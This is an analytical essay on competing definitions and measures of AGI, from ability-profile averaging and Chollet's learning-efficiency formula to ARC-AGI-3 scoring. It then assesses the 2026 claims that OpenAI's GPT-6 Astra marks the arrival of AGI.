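| Lowest score | 0% | 1% | 30% |

Using the arithmetic mean assumes that strengths fully make up for gaps, so a point gained in mathematics cancels a point lost in memory. Using the geometric mean assumes that every ability limits the whole. Halving any one score reduces the result by the same proportion, whichever ability it measures, and a score of zero in memory makes the result zero however high the mathematics score is. Taking the lowest score as the result assumes that strengths in other abilities do not help at all.

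*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that the arithmetic mean of ability scores overstates progress because human abilities depend on each other. For instance, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable storage. Fourati scores each model under a range of averaging rules, from the arithmetic mean to one stricter than the geometric mean, then averages the results. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

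Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole geometric mean zero. This gives GPT-5 a mean of 16%, but the figure depends heavily on the number he chose. Replacing the zero with a thousandth of full marks, for example, would give about 31%. He also points out that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's score on a difficult test of novel puzzles. This is weak support, since there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to agree.

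Multiplying scores can also give absurd results for people. A deaf adult who signs and writes might score zero for auditory processing. With full marks for almost everything else, she would get nearly 90% if the scores were added but zero if they were multiplied, although she is plainly generally intelligent. A total lack of long-term memory storage is more disabling than deafness, because it affects almost anything that takes longer than a day. The best rule would therefore treat some gaps as more serious than others, which neither addition nor multiplication does when every ability has equal weight.

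The choice of rule affects how close a system seems to AGI and whether it passes any lower threshold, but not what counts as AGI, because each rule gives 100% only when every ability is at 100%. A system with 55% for storage and 100% for every other ability would score 95.5% by addition, which passes Khoja's 95% threshold, but 94% by multiplication, which does not. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired by amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

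Some claims that AGI has arrived also compare AI with a well-educated adult but ignore gaps in AI's abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform such an adult on "many" cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under a definition based on task performance but not under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires every ability.

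### Human-level and economy-level AI

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as human-level AI, not economy-level AI. They ask whether a machine has the abilities of one educated person, and most educated people cannot do most jobs. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also reject profit as a measure of general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

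A system could meet the ten-ability definition of AGI without meeting OpenAI's. Suppose it gets full marks for all ten abilities but has no professional training and no body. It could not draft a merger agreement as well as a corporate lawyer, and it could not fill a tooth. It would therefore be AGI by its mental profile but would not outperform people at most economically valuable work. This might change, since its full marks for long-term storage suggest that it could learn many desk jobs.

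A system could also meet the economic definition of AGI but not the profile definition. After training on thousands of occupations, it might do 60% of paid work, measured by wages, better than people and without their help, yet retain nothing from one day to the next. Each morning, its software would load a file describing the previous day's work. Its score under the profile definition could be no higher than 90%, but an employer might not care about the missing memory as long as the file was good enough.

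### Whether human abilities suit machines

Factor analysis finds abilities by studying how people differ, so it cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. A machine might lack such an ability. Tests designed for people may also be less informative when a machine takes them. People who do well on a short memory test tend to do well at many untested tasks too, but a machine with the same score may not.

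Defenders of the definition can reply that an AGI should be able to do whatever educated adults can do, by whatever means, so the ten abilities need not match how a machine works inside. The tests also cover some things at which adults hardly differ, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. This defense makes the list reasonable as a set of requirements but weakens the claim that a few tests of each ability can represent everything people do with it.

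Krakauer used a technique related to factor analysis to see how abilities group in AI models, treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than g explains in people. Much of this probably reflects progress over time, since later models did better than early ones at everything. The next factor separated school word problems and programming from competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

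That second split puts word problems and competition mathematics on opposite sides, which fits poorly with a list that has one mathematical ability. But it explained only about 7% of the variation, and Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. In his analysis of four models from late 2024 onwards, using four benchmarks, the main factor explained 64% of the variation. This might mean newer models are more specialised, but four models are too few to tell.

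Researchers who start from human psychology also differ on which abilities to include. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, also lists ten, but it counts attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) as separate abilities. It does not list mathematics or reading separately, and it leaves speed for a different measurement because speed depends partly on hardware. The paper also predicts that machines will develop abilities that fit no human category, such as sensing distance with lasers, which some can already do.

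The paper proposes to compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and to report the share of them the system outperforms on each ability. Beating the median on all ten abilities would be a demanding standard. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only one person in 11 would meet it.

The choice of abilities also affects their weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another framework based on CHC, measures generality with five domains and assesses memory and speed separately. In the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, memory makes up three of the ten abilities. Merging those three into one and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65%. Keeping all ten but giving memory storage 20% of the total, with the rest split equally among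 the other nine, would lower the score to about 51%.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to emphasise breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. They publish the separate scores, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the total. This works well for comparing models, but because the total depends on the chosen weights, "57% of the way to AGI" is not a measured distance in the way that 57 kilometres is.

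### Leaked tests and borrowed memory

A developer can raise a system's score by training it on the test questions or close copies of them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and substituting similar ones to check for this. They define abilities by descriptions of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can keep writing new questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, although two graders may reach different scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* favours private tests that an independent party has checked. Private tests are harder to train on, but outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them.

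It is less clear how to treat tools. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that invents facts can search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because the system uses a strength to hide a weakness. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a memory that changes the model itself, such as a small add-on that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

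*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. But it concedes that a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has shown that it can search, not that it can remember. It suggests giving the people in the comparison the same tools. That would make the comparison fairer, but a memory test would still reveal little about memory if everyone could look up the answers.

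If a notes file earned GPT-5 full marks for long-term storage, its total score would rise from 57% to 67% when the ability scores are added, and from zero to 61% when they are combined by geometric mean. Notes might deserve credit for some parts of long-term storage but not others. A system that writes down a shopping list and reads it back the next day has done what the shopper needed. Notes are less likely to help with skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words, such as judging when a draft is good enough to send. A tester could give the system the same kind of work for a month and see whether it improves.

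## AGI as efficient learning of new skills

Some researchers define intelligence by how well a system learns, regardless of what it already knows. For them, a system's progress over a month of practice at an unfamiliar job would be better evidence of its intelligence than a perfect exam score on the first day.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. A maze, a game of chess or a job could each be an environment. Legg and Hutter turn their definition into a formula:

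Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and it is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and in which the total reward is never more than 1.

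Suppose E held only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit description and a complex one with a 13-bit description. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/8,192. A specialist that earned the full reward in the complex environment but none in the simple one would score about 0.0001. A beginner that earned half the reward in the simple environment but none in the complex one would score 0.0625, about 500 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

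Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because confirming that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that eventually finish. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent in a large random sample of environments, with a computable substitute for K.

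The formula also doesn't favour human tasks, because an environment's weight depends only on how short its description is. Comforting a grieving friend would take a very long program to describe, so it would get almost no weight. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of bias towards any species, and they accept that people might not score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing what human senses detect.

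They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the principle. The weights do seem hard to justify for anyone who wants to know how a machine would fare in a complex environment such as a hospital. The weights also depend partly on the programming language used to measure the descriptions, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

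### Skill and the practice it took

François Chollet, another AI researcher, disagreed with Legg and Hutter about human tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that one can measure intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to people are the only range anyone can yet assess in a meaningful way. Within that range, he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Each task contributes roughly this amount to a system's score:

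skill × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the useful information about the task that the system has at the start. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives while learning. Chollet measures both relative to the amount of information in a full solution. The difficulty of generalisation runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the final test differs from what the system's starting knowledge and practice have prepared it for. He then averages over tasks, giving more weight to the ones people value more. His terms rely on the lengths of shortest programs, as K does, so this formula can only be approximated too.

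Suppose two systems start with the same priors and learn a card game equally well, but one needs 20 practice games and the other needs 20,000. Each game offers both systems the same amount of useful information. A third system plays just as well with no practice, because its programmer wrote the winning strategy into it.

| System | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
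| Quick learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 800 | 0.0006 |
| Pre-programmed player | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The quick learner scores about 800 times as high as the slow one. The ratio is below 1,000 because both systems also started with some knowledge. The pre-programmed player scores zero because the test does not require it to generalise. In Chollet's terms, unlimited practice or built-in knowledge lets a developer "buy" skill without producing intelligence.

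An employer who wanted someone to play this one game forever would have no reason to prefer the quick learner. The difference would matter if the rules changed every week, since the slow learner would need another 20,000 games or so each time. Many jobs are somewhere in between.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Most people would call a brilliant surgeon intelligent even if she had taken twice as long as her classmates to qualify.

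The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, bases its definition of AGI on his idea. An AGI must be able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system that learned as well as people do would already qualify, even if it knew almost nothing and could not outperform anyone at economically valuable work. Mastering every existing job would satisfy the economic definition but not this one if the system could not learn a new job.

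### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the second grid of a new pair, with every cell correct.

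Chollet tried to limit both priors and experience. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols, only ideas that psychologists think people have from very early in life, such as objects, small numbers, goals and basic geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help, and each gives too few examples for ordinary statistical learning.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third benchmark, reports that the winner of a public competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by having a computer search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train a model during the test. The paper also reports that language models that answered without first reasoning did badly however large they were, and that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first to make real progress.

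ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. An average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version. The winning competition entry that year scored 24%.

These scores are weaker evidence of general intelligence than Chollet had hoped. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that a model with only 7 million parameters, designed for such puzzles, solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Leading developers can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions that a program confirms are correct. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt included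 neither the codes nor the name ARC.

The third version replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The player has to explore to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, plan how to win and revise the plan when it fails. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

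There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones for testing. To make practice on the public games less useful, the foundation made the private ones harder and gave them different mechanics. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it, not that a typical person can solve them all.

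### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The score for each level is (h/a)², capped slightly above 100%, where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so matching it is harder than matching a typical participant.

If people need 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Trial and error lowers the score sharply because the ratio of human to AI actions is squared. In official tests, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need, which saves money and hardly changes the scores.

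Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. An AI that matched people on the first three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and failed the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. An extra rule prevents unusual speed on early levels from making up for unfinished ones.

*ARC Prize 2025* equates this efficiency of action with efficiency of learning. That is reasonable within a game, because every action gives the player some information, and a player who learns more from each one needs fewer actions. But the score counts only moves in the game, not what the model learned beforehand or how much it reasons between moves.

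### Astra's two scores

At launch in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the 55 private games the foundation uses to test commercial models.

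The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The launch set-up was very similar, carrying a model's reply over to its next turn, so the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is close to a like-for-like comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

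| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning turned off than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run without it cost $26,098. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

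Critics have treated the higher score as inflated. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. It quotes two Stanford researchers who suspect OpenAI of searching for peak scores. Both figures are in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of six results. The choice made little difference, since the worst result with the adapter was 96.7%.

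The Standard harness is fairer for ranking models because every model works under the same conditions. For comparing Astra with people, there is a good case for the adapter. A human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, and would probably do much worse if she forgot everything after each move except what she had written down. The adapter gives Astra similar continuity without giving it any information about the games. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

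When people design a harness for particular games, a high score can reflect some of their intelligence as well as the model's. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked on the first game but not the second.

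How a game is presented can affect a model's performance as much as the model's strategy does. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. Given the grid as a table of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in six with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code. A person takes about ten. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the differences are large. A low score may therefore reflect poor vision more than slow learning.

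In one of the later results on the benchmark, Banwait reported in November 2026 that his own system scored 16.53 out of 100 on hidden games in the foundation's public competition. An earlier prize-winner had scored 1.21. Entrants must use openly available models on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection and nine hours for the whole test. These scores are not comparable with Astra's because the computing limits are so different.

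Banwait also lists self-reported scores near 100% from other teams on the public games, including about 99.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash with its own adapter. These scores are weak evidence of learning because, as *ARC-AGI-3* points out, anyone can get 100% on the public games by replaying a human's moves. The foundation has released a program that does this.

### Learning or a knack for puzzles

Astra learned as it played the private games. It had no instructions, and the ARC Prize Foundation had designed the games so that random play would almost never get past the opening levels. The foundation found that Astra recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and the moves it still had to make in a compact notation of its own. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected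 people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It says the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended problems of the real world. It also says it warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

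This caution is well founded, because the definition covers any skill a person can acquire. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, whereas learning to teach a class or manage a building site takes months or years. Feedback in that kind of learning is late and often misleading, and the learner has to retain lessons from months earlier. A system could learn small games as efficiently as people do and still be unable to learn these skills.

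One could reply that every test is a sample, and that a system able to work out dozens of unfamiliar games probably has some general ability to learn. Improvement on other kinds of tasks would support this. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should come with evidence that success on it correlates with success on real tasks. Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness, but Live Science reports that both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of general performance. This suggests that part of the gain may be specific to this kind of game. The evidence is not conclusive, because the index draws heavily on knowledge and trained skills, and a better learner does not necessarily have more of either.

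### Training and computation that go uncounted

Another objection is that the score leaves out the enormous amount of training that preceded Astra's few actions in each game. In the card-game example, this would be like letting the slow learner play 20,000 similar games and then counting only the next 20.

Human players also have years of experience and whatever evolution built into the brain. Chollet's formula handles both cases by including priors, so the objection applies to the benchmark more than to the definition. But nobody can calculate the priors of a large model or a person. Chollet therefore used tasks on which extra knowledge should help little. This works only if developers have not practised on close imitations of the tasks, and the foundation thinks they did so for the first two versions. Private games with new mechanics make such practice less useful, but nobody can tell from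 the score alone how much of it took place.

The score also does not account for computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation calculates that electricity equivalent to a player's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. An AI system can also try thousands of moves in a simulation of the game without any of them counting as actions, and Banwait designed his system to do this.

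Such a simulation is useful only if the system has already worked out the rules, so computation cannot fully replace learning. Legg and Hutter would leave computation out of the definition. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet also leaves computation out of his formula but says that one could add computation, time or energy where they matter. Astra learns these games "as efficiently as a human can" if efficiency is about experience, but it is still far from that standard if efficiency includes money or energy.

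### Adaptable specialists instead of AGI

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues accept that learning is what matters but propose replacing the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They use this term for a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

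They share the view in *The Relativity of AGI* that human competence is narrow. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better by specializing, so different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both points can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without those limits, and accepting both still leaves open which range of tasks AGI should cover.

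The argument for specialists is weaker against a definition based on learning than against one based on performance, because a system can be able to learn many skills without having mastered them all. A person who could have become either a surgeon or a pilot does not have to be both. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, and they differ mainly in rejecting the word "general" and the use of humans as the standard of comparison. They also concede that one system might match a specialist at protein folding by sending different tasks to different internal parts, in which case a general system could contain the specialists.

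Without humans as the standard, the definition also needs another way to decide which tasks count. There are infinitely many tasks that people cannot do, and most are pointless, so it includes only those with "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues leave that term open, but mention economic value and social agreement as possible meanings. If utility meant economic value, their definition would have the same problems with prices and unpaid work as OpenAI's.

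Measuring learning by time can also reverse Chollet's ranking. If a simulator lets the system that needs 20,000 card games play them in an hour, while the system that needs only 20 takes two hours, the first system ranks higher. Time may be the more useful measure for card games or chip design, where a computer can supply the practice. It would be a poor guide to how well either system could learn to run a school, because nobody can accurately simulate 20,000 school years and real practice can't be sped up.

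## One system judged by each definition: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, promoted the model's ARC-AGI-3 result but claimed much more for Astra than ARC Prize did. At a press briefing he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition.

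### What the companies claimed

OpenAI's written claims were more cautious. Its launch announcement uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks, and Business Standard notes that the launch materials make no formal claim to have reached AGI. When reporters asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

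In April, OpenAI and Microsoft had replaced their AGI terms with fixed dates, so no payment depended on the word and Brockman could use it loosely. Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, but calls the declaration flippant and argues that it undercuts the company's actual work.

Brockman had given a clearer standard earlier in the year. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says he is "70 to 80% there" and expects a "jagged" AGI within a couple of years, with a floor high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This is close to an all-tasks definition that excludes physical work. A floor is demanding because it depends on a system's worst results, which a high average can hide.

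Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, went further. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal reports that he credited more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and said another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online. According to Fortune (2026), he had put the first number at 300,000 in an earlier post, which he deleted.

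Huang had already declared AGI in March, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, pointed out that no one could agree on what that meant. R&D World calls Huang's standard modest, since it required only an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. If AGI had arrived by that standard in March, Astra could not mark its arrival in September, so Huang must have had another standard in mind, which he didn't state. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had called the term effectively meaningless not long before the September post.

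OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has dismissed the term while making similar claims. He called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast around the time of the launch. In November he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most cases, and that this had not been true at the start of the year. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* objects that he offered no specific evidence. On 1 December, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Neither of these two later remarks, as reported, mentions AGI. Brockman and Huang do not appear to have withdrawn their claims. OpenAI did abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but for safety reasons,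 which don't bear on whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

### The replies

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a post by the research and consulting firm Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Fortune reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Marcus's more substantial argument, which Expansión takes from his blog, is that Astra has made important advances in areas such as programming, but nobody has shown it has the general abilities conventional definitions require.

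Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports two Australian academics' different reasons for doubt. One of them, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and he expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no example, so this is a prediction, but one good example would refute a claim about all tasks. Walsh also regards ARC-AGI-3 as a test of one part of intelligence and doubts there will ever be a single test of AGI.

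Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions. She argues that the Charter's reference to economically valuable work includes a value judgement, because wages, regulation and social choices determine what counts as valuable. She also thinks it favours productivity over ethical judgement, care and democratic reasoning. She asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", smarter at what, and with what tools. She does not believe Astra has achieved AGI because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, that is a reason to withhold a verdict, since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

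Forrester concludes that Astra is "competent AGI", the lowest of its four stages. It bases this on its August 2025 definition of AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It credits Astra with tool-building because the model wrote its own program libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. It says Astra learns new skills only within a single session, and it calls collaboration the weakest of the three abilities because current models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months.

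Forrester wrote its criteria 13 months before the claim, so it can't have fitted them to Astra. But Forrester's general definition requires autonomy across domains, while its lowest stage only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision. A supervised legal assistant could perhaps reach that stage without being general or autonomous. Forrester, in turn, accuses Marcus of changing his standard. He helped write the profile definition but now relies on ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. Even if this criticism is fair, it doesn't provide the evidence missing from Huang's post.

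### Astra's scores on office and computer work

OpenAI's announcement includes several tests that resemble parts of a desk job. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with the highest-scoring Claude model that OpenAI listed for each test.

| Test | Type of work | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best listed Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
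| OSWorld 2.0, offline part | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across several applications | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | Data analysis | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% (Fable 5) |
| OpenAI's design tasks | Design | 50.0% | 47.4% | 35.8% (Fable 5) |

Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam measures success under the test's own marking rules. It does not show that Astra outperforms people at "most" office work, because OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. Astra would be well behind professionals if they scored 90%, but well ahead if they scored 40%. The lack of a human score also makes the 41.4% on AutomationBench hard to interpret, because people make mistakes in long workflows too.

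The OSWorld figure includes partial credit. If every task had four equally weighted steps, a system that always completed three of them would score 75% without finishing any task. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access, though much office work requires it. For every test in the table, OpenAI reports each model's best result across reasoning effort levels, and a customer may not know in advance which level to choose.

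Independent results were less favourable. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis' version of the workplace benchmark, which compares AI models with each other. Astra also did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. On Artificial Analysis' general index, OpenAI reports scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. If that index measured progress towards AGI, Fable 5.1 would have a better claim than Astra, and Sol's claim would be nearly as good as Astra's. The case that Astra in particular marks the arrival of AGI therefore depends mostly on the tests where it made large gains, such as ARC-AGI-3 and AutomationBench.

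OpenAI describes Astra as more autonomous than earlier models because it fills routine gaps in its instructions and keeps working while it waits for an answer to a question. It still leaves consequential decisions to a person, as a junior employee would, and a sensible employer may want this. If "highly autonomous" in the Charter means working out which tasks need doing, none of these tests measures it, because each begins with an assigned task.

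### Verdicts under five definitions

The following table applies to GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI launched it. GPT-6.2 Astra has since improved on some of its scores.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Scores of 41% to 73% on desk-work tests | Undecided for desk work; not met if physical work counts and makes up at least half the total | A comparison with workers on a representative sample of paid work |
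| All-tasks: matches people at everything they do | Agents failed many research tasks that people do | Not met | Little for a negative verdict, since one clear failure is enough |
| All-tasks at scale: also cheap, fast and reliable | About 75% dearer per task than Sol on Artificial Analysis' general tests | Not met, because it includes the all-tasks requirement | The cost of human work of the same quality, with checking included |
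| Profile: matches an educated adult on ten mental abilities | No published score | None | The full set of tests, especially long-term memory storage |
| Learning-efficiency: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Matched or beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's harness | Supported for small games; undecided for "any skill" | Tests of skills that take people months to learn |

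The firmest verdict is that Astra does not meet the all-tasks definition. In October, weeks after its launch, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations recent models designed for them were useful. People at both organisations do this work for a living. If "all tasks" means only those that people can typically do, this evidence is weaker, because few people can design an AI evaluation. Walsh's eight-year-old would then provide better counterexamples. It is also still unproven that Astra meets Brockman's own standard, because the average scores give little indication of its floor on computer tasks.

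Astra could do much better under Morris and colleagues' scale, which requires a "Competent" AGI to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has published percentiles for enough tasks to tell whether it meets that standard. The Charter's requirement of "most" economically valuable work also leaves room for Astra to qualify. Someone who counted only computer work could reasonably expect Astra or a near successor to qualify, but nobody has yet made the comparison needed to check.

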